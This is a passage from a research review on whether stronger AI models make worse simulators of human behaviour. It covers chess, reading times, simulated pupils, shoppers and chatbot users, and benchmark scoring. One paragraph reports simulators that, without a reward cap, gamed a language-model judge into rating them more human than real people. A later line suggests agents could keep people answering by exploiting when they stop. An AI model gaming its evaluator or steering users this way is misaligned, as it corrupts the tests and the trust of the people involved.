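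Developers can try to make simulated users more varied by giving them different descriptions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites Schwartz's study as one source for the attributes of its 44 simulated users, who ask AI agents to do tasks on websites. Agents met 69% of the requirements when they received the original instructions, but 44% when the simulated users made the requests in their own words. However, a session ends only when the agent finishes or runs out of turns, so an impatient user can't leave early.

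### The experiment that is missing

No study has measured how stopping varies with model capability while keeping the task and training constant. Lu and colleagues tested the widest range of capability, but their scores measure how often a model predicted the right ending, which doesn't show how good an option had to be before the model stopped.

Caplin and colleagues' lists of sums would be a good starting point because they come with human data and a method for estimating the amount at which people stop. But every list contains something to take, so the experiment would also need rounds in which players can leave with a fixed payment instead. Researchers could then distinguish accepting an option too soon from leaving too late. Charging players a small fee for each option they examine would add a known cost to the effort of searching, and researchers could vary the fee to see how people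 and simulators respond.

The rules should vary too, because they affect whether people stop too early or too late. According to *Human Speed-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Search* (2010), people tend to stop too early when they want the best option and must accept or reject each one on sight, but tend to search for too long when searching is costly and they can go back to earlier options. A simulator that always stopped slightly early would look human only under the first set of rules.

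Players would also need many rounds. Goldstein, Suri and colleagues (2017) found in *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* that people who searched repeatedly through the same range of values soon learned to stop at nearly the best point. A simulator that matched beginners might therefore match the same people poorly ten games later.

The study should use at least five model sizes from one family. Each size should be tested as a base model and after the same post-training, with reasoning on and off where possible. Each model would simulate the same few hundred people, given a description of each person and their first few rounds. It would do this once by making the choices as that person and once by predicting what the person would choose. Researchers would compare the full spread of stopping points as well as the average.

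If looser limits make simulators less faithful to human behavior, their standard for stopping should rise with capability and exceed the human standard, even in base models. If post-training is the cause, base models should stay close to people at every size, while their post-trained versions buy too readily or fail to leave.

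## Is there a peak at middling skill in chess, schoolwork and reading?

Reading times show a true peak, and judgements of how hard school maths questions are probably show one too, but chess programs do not become less like people as they get stronger. Where fidelity falls, it seems to fall mainly because strong models draw on more knowledge than people have, rather than because they search for longer.

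### Chess programs and human moves

Chess websites such as Lichess rate players' skill and record every move they make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) used these records to test whether weakening a chess program makes it more like a person. They took games from players in nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900 (the average on Lichess is about 1525), and counted how often a program chose the move the person had played. They left out opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves by players who were short of time.

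The researchers weakened one program, Stockfish, by limiting how many moves ahead it could look, which is close to bounded rationality in Simon's sense. Another program, Leela, learns by playing against itself, so they tested copies from different stages of its training. The table shows how well each version matched players in the rating band it predicted best.

| Program | Match with human moves, from the weakest version to the strongest |
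|---|---|
| Stockfish | 39.1%, 35.4%, 39.8%, 40.6%, 41.1% |
| Leela | 26.3%, 31.4%, 37.1%, 40.2%, 46.0% |

Neither program's accuracy at predicting people's moves peaks at middling strength. Stockfish's accuracy dips near the weak end, and its strongest versions predicted moves best in almost every skill band, even among fairly weak players.

*Maia-2* (2024) later reported a similar result. Stockfish's average match with human moves rose from 38.4% to 40.4% as it looked further ahead, while Leela's stayed at about 44%. The largest drop was in Leela's match with players rated over 2000, which fell from 48.7% to 47.1% and then partly recovered in the strongest version. So the match does not clearly fall at any human rating as the program gets stronger.

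One reason is that counting matches can hide a peak that comparing whole distributions would reveal. As with survey answers, always giving the most common response matches more people than reproducing the full spread of responses. The best move is often the most common one, so a model that always plays it can match many players.

The other reason is that a program and a person can be equally good at chess and still make different mistakes. Stockfish loses more often when you limit how far it looks ahead, but it doesn't make the errors that weak human players make.

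### Programs that learn from people

McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore built Maia, which has a design like Leela's but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from one rating band. These figures from *Maia-2* compare some of those versions with the strongest engines and with a newer single model that takes the players' ratings as input.

| Program | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600 to 2000 | Over 2000 |
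|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, strongest version | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Of the three Maias, the one trained on 1500-rated players best predicts players rated between 1600 and 2000, so accuracy does peak at middling skill here. But that skill belongs to the players the model imitates. All three versions have the same design and amount of training, so the peak is no evidence about model capability.

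When models that predict human moves differ in size, the larger ones match people better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Maia-3 with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters, which matched 55.4%, 56.6% and 57.1% of human moves. They also used the same design in the chess engine Leela, which made it much stronger. The design can therefore be used either to imitate people or to play stronger chess, depending on how the model is trained.

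General language models can also learn to predict human moves to some extent. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* that GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maias. As far as they know, OpenAI had not trained GPT-3.5 specifically for chess. Their model, Allie, matched 55.7%. Doubling Allie's size helped only slightly, because the supply of human games limited what it could learn.

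Extra calculation can make a program's play more or less human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that letting Maia search ahead reduced its match with human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. However, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that search improves the prediction of human moves in chess and Go if it stays close to the moves that a model trained on human games rates as likely.

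These results count against the premise that a simulator acts on its own limits. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside Maia-2 when it plays as a weak player. They collected more than a million positions in which the model finds the best move at a high rating setting but blunders at a low one, lowering its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from the model's internal activity.

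The classifiers were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's final layer, the model found the best move in 82.8% of these positions at the lowest settings, up from 14.4%. The model therefore still represents the threat when it plays as a beginner, but does not act on it. This shows that a simulator can hold more knowledge than a person uses and still play like that person. But Maia-2 learned to do this from billions of positions in human games, so a general model may not be able to do so from a prompt.

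### The curse of knowledge

In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber published an experiment on what they called the curse of knowledge. They showed people companies' actual earnings and asked them to predict what less informed people had forecast. The predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, even though participants would have earned more money by ignoring those figures. Letting people trade on their predictions in a market roughly halved the error.

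A simulator under this curse would fail to set aside what it knows when it plays someone who knows less. This could produce an inverted U, as the argument from looser limits could, because a weak model knows less than the person it plays and a strong one knows more. But this explanation doesn't depend on when anyone stops searching. If a pupil has never learned what a hypotenuse is, a simulator that knows the word will do better than the pupil however soon it stops thinking, so giving it the pupil's aspiration level would not help.

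If the curse of knowledge is the cause, simulators should do worst on questions that depend on knowledge the person lacks. If the cause is instead a difference in search, they should do worst on questions that people could answer but give up on too soon.

### Playing a pupil

Strong models are very poor at imitating weak pupils when given only a prompt. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who had answered questions about short texts. The prompt asked each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and warned that the pupil might not always be right.

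| | Correct answers | Distance from pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 68.7% | |
| A second group of pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

The distance compares two spreads of scores across pupils and is zero when they are identical. By this measure, random guessing was closer to the pupils than any model was. In each pair, the stronger model was further from the pupils than the weaker one. However, Balog and Bakken tested no model that scores near the pupils' level, so their results show only the decline after a possible peak.

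*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 21 models on four exams. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the SAT maths test, for example, GPT-5 scored 92.4% normally and 91.4% as a weak student. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which strong models performed like the top 5% of American pupils, and in which smaller models sometimes resembled people more.

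Weaker models matched real pupils' results more closely in a larger simulation of school classes. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used open models to simulate classes of 300 pupils at four levels of ability. It took questions from a national US maths test and compared the share of simulated pupils who got each one right with the real share. For questions from the final year of school, the correlation between the two shares was 0.74 and 0.78 for two Gemma models that solved 72% and 74% of all the questions themselves, but only 0.51 and 0.62 for two Qwen models that solved 93%.

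Llama 3.1 8B does not fit this trend. It solved 81% of the questions, fewer than the Qwen models, but its correlation was just 0.44. Among the other models, the results for 8th-grade questions do suggest a peak. The correlation rises from 0.61 for the smaller of two Gemma models to 0.72 for the larger, more accurate one, then falls to about 0.6 for the Qwen models. But the rise is between models from the same developer and the fall is between models from different developers, so this curve has the same weakness as the one Su and colleagues reported.

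A high correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated pupils made the same mistakes as real ones. The two groups' most popular wrong answers matched on 31% to 47% of questions. Acquaye and colleagues describe this as modestly above chance, which they put at 20% to 25%. But a question with four options has only three wrong answers, so chance is 33%, and the worst models may have done no better.

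### Judging which questions pupils find hard

Li and colleagues also gave models the correct answer to each question and asked them to rate how hard students would find it. The table shows how strongly these ratings correlated with the measured difficulty. The models are all from OpenAI and are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
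| US medical licensing | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT maths | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.24** | **0.40** | **0.44** | **0.34** |

Three of the four exams show an inverted U. The fall in maths is much too large to be sampling error, since the test has 1,385 questions.

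The prompt explains some of the fall. Li and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over several prompts, including some that asked it to think as a weak, average or strong student. GPT-5's average correlation then rose to 0.47, the same as GPT-4o's. But in maths, GPT-5's correlation was still well below GPT-4o's, at 0.40 compared with 0.65.

GPT-5 is also the only reasoning model of the four. Reasoning alone is probably not the cause, since turning it on in Qwen3-32B lowered the correlation in maths only from 0.52 to 0.48 and raised the average from 0.31 to 0.36. Post-training could still be responsible, because OpenAI changed that too.

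Li and colleagues attribute the poor ratings to the curse of knowledge, and the stronger models did rate questions as easier than students found them. But the curse should distort ratings most on the medical exam, which depends heavily on specialised facts. More than 90% of the models could answer 70% of the questions that medical students found hardest. Yet the medical exam is the only one on which ratings kept improving as models got stronger.

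Results from a newer model support the exception. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same medical questions, and 0.49 on an exam for physician assistants. A judge may need a good deal of medical knowledge to see why a question is hard, and that benefit may outweigh the curse.

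Models also do not seem to judge difficulty mainly by their own experience. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56% of the time, when chance is 50%. A person under the curse of knowledge would presumably think that what is easy for them is easy for others, so their ratings should match their own results much more closely.

The curse is therefore a good explanation for models that cannot play weak pupils, but only a partial one for models that misjudge difficulty. Satisficing may matter too, because some pupils surely stop reading before they reach the relevant sentence. These studies don't measure how long pupils spent on each question, so they can't distinguish pupils who gave up from those who didn't understand.

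### Reading times

People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict from the words before it. Researchers measure how hard a word is to predict by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A model is more human-like in this sense if its surprisal better predicts how long people spend on each word.

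Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times more accurately. But in 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler tested thirteen models from two families and found that the predictions got steadily worse as the models got larger. The larger models underestimated how long people spend reading some words, especially names. A model that has memorised a lot of text can often predict an unusual name that surprises a human reader.

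In another study that year, Oh and Schuler tested models at many points during their training. For most models of a modern size, the fit improved until the model had seen about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then got worse. That is early in training, because developers train language models on far more text. A year later, with Shisen Yue, they showed that increasing model size worsened the fit most for the rarest words, which larger models predict too well.

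This is a true peak, and stronger evidence than any of the simulator curves. The comparison follows individual models through training and keeps the readers, texts and measure the same. The models are base models, so post-training cannot be the cause. The argument from looser limits predicts an inverted U in base models, and here the loosening limit is on knowledge and memory. Simon's bounded rationality covers such limits, but satisficing has no role in the result, because the models don't choose anything or decide when to stop.

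Later work suggests that larger models still contain more human-like expectations than their final output shows. In 2024 Tong Liu, Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg raised the temperature to make models' predictions less confident, which improved the fit to reading times. In 2025 Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues took predictions from the internal layers of large models instead of the final layer, and these fitted human data at least as well as smaller models' predictions did. As with Maia-2, the final output can be a poor guide to what the model contains. Binz and colleagues note that base models predict reading times better than instruction-tuned ones, so post-training also makes the fit worse.

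### Intuitive errors

Some questions lead people to a quick wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They seem to be satisficing.

In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave new versions of such questions to a series of OpenAI models. The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. Larger ones increasingly gave the tempting answer, as people do, but the later ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. Human-like mistakes therefore rose and then fell as models became more capable.

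The ChatGPT models remained accurate when the researchers stopped them from writing out any reasoning. This makes the result weaker evidence for the argument from looser limits than if the models had avoided the mistakes by thinking for longer. The fall also came when OpenAI changed how it trained its models. Binz and colleagues describe the same loss of human-like biases in several other studies and associate it with more extensive post-training, which is probably the better explanation here.

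In the same year, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had models simulate many different participants in four well-known experiments, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues had not asked the models to play anyone. The simulations reproduced the main findings of three experiments. The fourth asks people to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. People's guesses vary widely, but with some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, which Aher and colleagues called a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

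The curse of knowledge fits this result very well. A difference in stopping rules would not explain the gap, because someone who doesn't know the melting point of aluminium can't find it by thinking for longer. Balog and Bakken's near-perfect pupils show that the distortion was still present in 2026.

A weaker model would avoid the distortion but would not necessarily be more human. In 2024 Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi tested seven language models on classic reasoning problems and found that the models' mistakes were often ones that people don't typically make.

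## Does imposing human limits make a strong model more human?

Building human limits into the simulator can make a strong model more human, but telling the model to behave like a limited person works unreliably. Training on records of what people did can also work, and it doesn't require anyone to specify a limit.

Imposing human limits on a strong simulator tests the argument from looser limits. If that argument is right, taking away the simulator's advantages in memory, calculation or search should close the gap between its behavior and human behavior.

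### Telling a model to be limited

The easiest way to impose a limit is to describe it in the prompt. Balog and Bakken's simulated pupils were near-perfect when the prompt warned only that a pupil might not always be right. They then gave two models a more explicit prompt describing a below-average reader who gets 65–70% of questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. It barely changed Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, which went from 27.9 to 27.7 percentage points above the real pupils'. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the real pupils' accuracy.

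Other instructions have too much effect. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that hand-written instructions about behaviour push simulators to unnatural extremes, an effect it calls "directive amplification". For example, a simulator told to be impatient might complain in every message. The extremes vary greatly between models, so a prompt that works with one model may produce a very different user with another. Leaving the instructions out doesn't solve the problem, because the simulators' default style matched real users' only 6–8% of the time.

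Zhu and colleagues had more success when they replaced the hand-written instructions with 7,275 profiles extracted from over 14,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. The simulators' match with real users on five aspects of behaviour rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. A prompt can therefore help if it describes how real people behave, but even these simulators matched the real user less than half the time.

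### A pupil who remembers four facts

Balog and Bakken also tried taking information away from the model instead of asking it to ignore what it knew. Their simulated pupil takes the reading test in three steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts that it expects the questions to be about. It may not answer anything yet.
2. The program deletes the text from the model's input.
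3. The model answers each question as a 10- or 11-year-old would, using only its list of facts.

If a question depends on a fact that is not on the list, the model has to guess. The limit of four comes from the psychologist Nelson Cowan, who estimated that adults can hold about four items in working memory. Children can hold no more than that. In a second version, the model sees the question before choosing facts and may keep only two, like a pupil who scans the text for an answer.

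The table shows how far the simulated pupils' scores were from real pupils' scores, using the same measure as the earlier comparison (lower values are closer).

| Model | Persona prompt only | Two facts, question first | Four facts, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.679 | 0.475 | 0.093 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.634 | 0.467 | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.646 | 0.418 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.732 | 0.618 | 0.188 |
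| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.713 | 0.470 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.120 |

The four-fact limit reduced the distance by 73% to 88%. Balog and Bakken also varied the limit from two facts to twelve in two of the models, and the simulated scores moved further from the pupils' as the limit rose. This is good evidence for the argument from looser limits, because each model and its training stayed the same and only the memory limit changed.

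However, the simulated pupils did not find the same questions hard. Balog and Bakken compared two groups of real pupils and found a correlation of 0.90 between the shares who got each question right. The correlation between simulated and real pupils was only 0.22 to 0.38 with four facts and 0.29 to 0.46 with two. Random guessing had a correlation of 0.41 with real pupils, probably because a guess is more likely to be right on a true-or-false question than on one where several boxes must all be correct, and pupils find the second kind harder too. Only two models clearly beat guessing, both in the two-fact version.

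A much cruder method matched the spread of scores almost as well as the four-fact limit. Balog and Bakken randomly changed correct answers from the persona prompt to wrong ones until the average score equalled the pupils'. The distance fell to 0.102 for Llama and 0.093 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But it is implausible that children understand the whole text and then get some answers wrong at random. The four-fact limit better predicted which questions pupils found hard, with a rank correlation of about 0.30 for both models, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for the random changes.

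The results were about as good when the model listed twelve facts and the program kept four at random, so it mattered little which facts were kept. Balog and Bakken therefore claim only that limiting the amount of information helps, not that their simulator reads like a child. A child may remember an irrelevant detail or misunderstand a sentence, while the model records accurate facts and is still good at ruling out wrong options. This may be why the stronger OpenAI and Gemini models remained further from the pupils than the weaker ones, even with the same limit.

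This simulator does not satisfice, because it never decides that it has read enough.

### A shopper who hesitates

A simulated shopper called Hesitator is closer to satisficing. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as a way to test sales agents. When an agent recommends more than three products, Hesitator first discards any that break a firm requirement, such as the shopper's budget. It then scores the rest on their features and rejects them all if the best score is below a threshold. This threshold, which is higher for picky shoppers, works like an aspiration level, but Hesitator takes the best product rather than the first acceptable one.

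Even then, the shopper may put off buying because the choice is overwhelming. A language model rates how difficult the choice is, for example because there are many products or none is clearly best. The program converts these ratings into an effect size, d, using a 2015 meta-analysis of experiments on choice overload. The probability of accepting the product is

P = sin²(arcsin √0.5 − d/2)

This gives 50% when d is 0, 26% when d is 0.5, and 74% when d is −0.5, which represents an easy choice.

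Li and colleagues added this decision procedure to three existing simulators. Without it, PersonaLens bought electronics in 60% of sessions when overload was low and 70% when it was severe. With it, those figures were 90% and 35%. Each figure comes from only 40 sessions, but the other two simulators also bought less under severe overload once they had the procedure.

Hesitator also produces an inverted U, with purchases rising and then falling as the shopper receives more information. In 1974, consumer researchers reported a similar pattern for the quality of people's decisions. Hesitator's curve relates purchases to the amount of information, while Su and colleagues' curve relates fidelity to model size, so neither is evidence for the other.

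The fall in purchases is also weak evidence that Hesitator behaves like people, because the overload effect is part of its formula. Li and colleagues checked its behaviour against patterns from published research, not against people shopping with the same agent. The research on choice overload is mixed. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments.

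### A computer user with limited attention

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) simulates people using desktop programs. One module selects the parts of the screen that the simulated user notices, and others retrieve relevant knowledge, interpret the situation, form an intention and choose an action. The modules that interpret and decide receive only what the simulated user has noticed.

COGENT predicted a person's exact next action 59.8% of the time when given the same screens the person saw. An ordinary computer-using agent told to simulate a user was right 53.7% of the time, although both ran on GPT-5.4. When the simulators carried out tasks themselves, COGENT's action sequences were also closer to people's, with a distance of 0.511 compared with 0.612 for the ordinary agent. The distance between two people was 0.344.

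Part of this advantage may come from extra computation, since COGENT calls the language model several times for each action. Chi and colleagues gave the ordinary agent a similar number of calls by having it propose five actions and choose one by majority vote. Its distance fell to 0.532, not significantly different from COGENT's. COGENT still came closer to the overall mix of clicks, typing and other actions.

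Chi and colleagues then changed one part of COGENT at a time, in a slightly different setup.

| Version of COGENT | Exact match with the person's next action |
|---|---|
| Full version | 57.3% |
| Sees the whole screen | 58.3% |
| Carries no memory from step to step | 56.9% |
| Has only the overall goal, with no intermediate intentions | 58.7% |
| Does not check whether its last action worked | 53.6% |

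Only the last of these changes made a significant difference. A fifth change, which restricted the actions COGENT could consider, also lowered the score, but mainly because it produced more invalid answers. Letting COGENT see the whole screen did not detectably lower its score, so its advantage does not seem to come from limited attention.

The part that helped, checking the result of the last action, is an ability rather than a limit. Without it, COGENT lost 223 matches, 106 of them at points where the person had stopped. A simulator apparently needs to track what the person has achieved so far to predict when they will stop. This fits Simon's account of when people stop.

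### Training on what people did

Developers can train a model on human behaviour and let it learn whatever limits people have, instead of specifying a limit themselves. To build UserLM, Naous and colleagues trained Llama models to write the user's side of about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, including a marker for where the user left. The models received a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details.

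They measured fidelity by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. These are the results for users' messages in a separate set of conversations.

| Type of model | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5 | 40.9 |
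| Assistant | 20.8 | 36.3 |
| UserLM | 10.3 | 7.4 |

The larger assistant predicted users less well than the smaller one, which fits Naous and colleagues' claim that better assistants make worse simulators. After training on users' messages, however, the larger model was better. Greater size therefore seems to hurt only when the model was trained for a different role. This result is only suggestive, because it compares just two sizes, from slightly different generations of Llama.

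The base models did worst, perhaps because they had not learned the format of a chat. But a UserLM trained from a base model predicted users better than one trained from an assistant, as one would expect if assistant training leaves habits that later training does not fully remove.

UserLM did less well at simulating customers. On Zhou and colleagues' index of simulated customers, UserLM-8B scored 62.0, while Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 69.5. The other three specially trained models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM was trained on conversations in which people chatted freely with ChatGPT, without having to follow detailed instructions about a return or a flight.

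In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model of the same name on people's responses in psychology experiments. The model has a similar weakness outside its training, as the game about filling fishing nets showed.

#### Rewarding replies that pass for human

One person could write many different replies to the same message, so a simulator trained to copy the actual reply may not learn to respond like that person. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a language model judge sees a user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real. The simulator's reward increases with the rating, but only up to 5. In early experiments without this cap, simulators learned to look more human to the judge than real people did.

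After this training, Qwen3-8B's replies were hard to tell from real ones. Human judges asked to pick the real reply chose the simulated one 57% of the time for chatbot conversations and 50% for Reddit discussions. When the same model was trained to match the content of the real reply instead, the rates were 50% for conversations and 52% for Reddit, so the new reward helped only with conversations.

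GPT-5 was not in this human test. The language-model judge rated it slightly higher than Qwen3-8B without the new training. That Qwen3-8B was already an assistant, run with its reasoning mode off, so we can't conclude from the small lead that GPT-5 is no better than a base model. Still, the new training raised the judge's ratings more than switching to GPT-5 did.

#### Teaching a model how to reason about users

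Records of human behaviour are not always enough to make a model more human. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what users of a Chinese short-video app would do, such as whether they would like a video, how long they would watch and what they would write to customer service. They used 9,881 training examples from 200 users and tested the models on other people.

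| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8 |
| Before training, in reasoning mode | 30.8 |
| Trained on users' actions alone | 31.6 |
| Trained on actions and free-form reasoning | 34.3 |
| Trained on actions and structured reasoning | 41.4 |

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.5. In the structured version, the model's reasoning covers the user's background, recent interests, mood and tiredness, and how well the video suits them. The model then classifies the user's choice as deliberate or random and makes its prediction. A larger model wrote the example reasoning, and Chen and colleagues kept only the examples whose conclusion matched what the user did.

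Tiredness and random choice are human limits, so this result partly supports the argument from looser limits. But the reasoning also covers tastes and background, and it is hard to separate the effect of each step. In a smaller model, leaving out the step on recent interests, mood and tiredness reduced the score for yes-or-no actions from 28.8 to 19.7, while leaving out all five steps reduced it only to 21.8.

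Across four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, scores rose with size both before and after this training. All four models are small, so these results cannot show whether scores fall in larger ones.

### Decision models

Decision models are a new kind of AI model that chooses among a fixed set of options by returning a probability for each, without writing out any reasoning. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models on a survey about household spending, several economic games and a real experiment with job applicants.

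In all three settings, the four strongest decision models came closer to the spread of human answers than the language models did. In the job experiment, applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the pay gap changed, the choices of both people and decision models shifted gradually. The language models switched abruptly from one job to the other, as a softmax chooser with very high precision would.

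Decision models may seem more human because of the format of their answers, which is at least as likely an explanation as the limit of having no written reasoning. A decision model can express a 70–30 split in a single response, while the language models had to produce it by varying their answers. A fairer comparison would also have asked the language models for percentages. In the economic games, the language models were better than the decision models at giving the typical human answer.

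No one has shown that human data explains the result either. Saxena and colleagues recommend training decision models on human choices as a next step. They also found that stronger decision models were generally closer to people than weaker ones, whereas on the falling side of an inverted U, stronger models would be further from people.

Nearly all the models were much less prone to one human limit, inattention. Between 25% and 30% of the job applicants seem to have paid no attention and chosen at random, while the estimate was below 10% for every model except one, which behaved almost entirely at random. Saxena and colleagues removed this inattention before comparing the choices, so the models would look worse if they had to reproduce what applicants actually did.

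### Does a repair reveal the cause?

A fix can work without reversing the cause of the problem, as the randomly spoiled answers in the reading test show. The experiment that varied the pupil's memory is more convincing, because the simulated scores changed steadily with the memory limit. But people fail at that task because they forget or misunderstand. Simulated customers are too wordy, too polite and too ready to buy, and a smaller memory would not obviously correct any of that.

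Training on human behaviour helps to repair both kinds of fault, so its success doesn't show which cause matters more. It might work by teaching a model to forget and give up as people do, or by removing the habits of an assistant. UserLM did better when trained from a base model, which supports the second explanation, at least for conversation.

A more direct test would impose the same memory limit on a base model and on the assistant made from it. If looser limits cause the gap, both models should be too accurate without the limit and become more human by similar amounts with it. If post-training causes the gap, the base model should already be close to people without the limit, and adding it might make the model less human. The studies of Hesitator, COGENT and the simulated pupils used only post-trained models.

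## How does simulator capability affect tests of AI agents?

Benchmark builders still usually make a simulated user by telling a released model to play one, so their main decision is which model to use. A weak model can ruin a test by forgetting what the user wanted. Among models that don't forget, capability is a poor guide to whether an agent's score with the simulated user will match its score with people.

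### How an unfaithful simulator changes the score

On τ-bench, agents usually succeed more often with simulated customers than with people. Simulators tend to volunteer information, tolerate mistakes and stay to the end, and each behavior affects the test differently.

If a simulated customer gives an order number in its first message, an agent that would have forgotten to ask for it is not penalized. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the same 375 customer-service tasks with seven different simulators. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This had no consistent effect on whether the agent passed, but the agent made about one fewer tool call in the runs it passed. The test can therefore stop measuring how well the agent gathers information without any change in the score.

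A simulator that tolerates mistakes can hide differences between agents. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real work sessions with a simulator in the user's place. In one session, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent made both images, while another only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called each agent's work "perfect".

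A simulator can also do part of the agent's work. In another session, a real user complained that a program's display wasn't updating, while the simulator, GPT-5.6 Terra, named the faulty code and suggested a fix. Its messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as real users' messages did. A weaker model could not have given this help, so the simulator's capability makes the test too easy here.

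These habits would do little harm to a ranking if they raised every agent's score equally, but patience helps slow agents most. Suppose that a thorough agent needs ten messages from the user and solves 90% of problems, while a quick one needs four and solves 80%. Suppose also that simulated users never leave, but people have a 5% chance of leaving after each message. The thorough agent would then score higher than the quick one with simulated users but lower with people.

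| Agent | Messages needed | Success with simulated users | People who stay to the end | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10 | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Quick | 4 | 80% | 81% | 65% |

The thorough agent wins by 10 points in the simulation and loses by 11 with people. The ranking reverses once a user's chance of leaving exceeds about 2% per message.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant trained with simulated users whose impatience followed a simple rule. Real impatience is probably less regular. The study reports that people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, and suggests that they stop once they feel they have said enough. This is close to satisficing, and it means an agent could keep people answering longer by asking about things they still want to explain.

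### The same agent with different simulators

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent scored highest when the two newest models simulated the user, as one would expect if stronger simulators make its job easier. But it scored no higher with Sonnet 3.7 than with GPT-4o, which Seshadri and colleagues regard as the weaker model. The tasks have also been public since June 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

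To compare simulated customers with real people, the researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person played the customer in four of 18 tasks. The tasks came from six levels of difficulty, set by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%). The calibration error is the average gap between people and simulator across these levels:

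Error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

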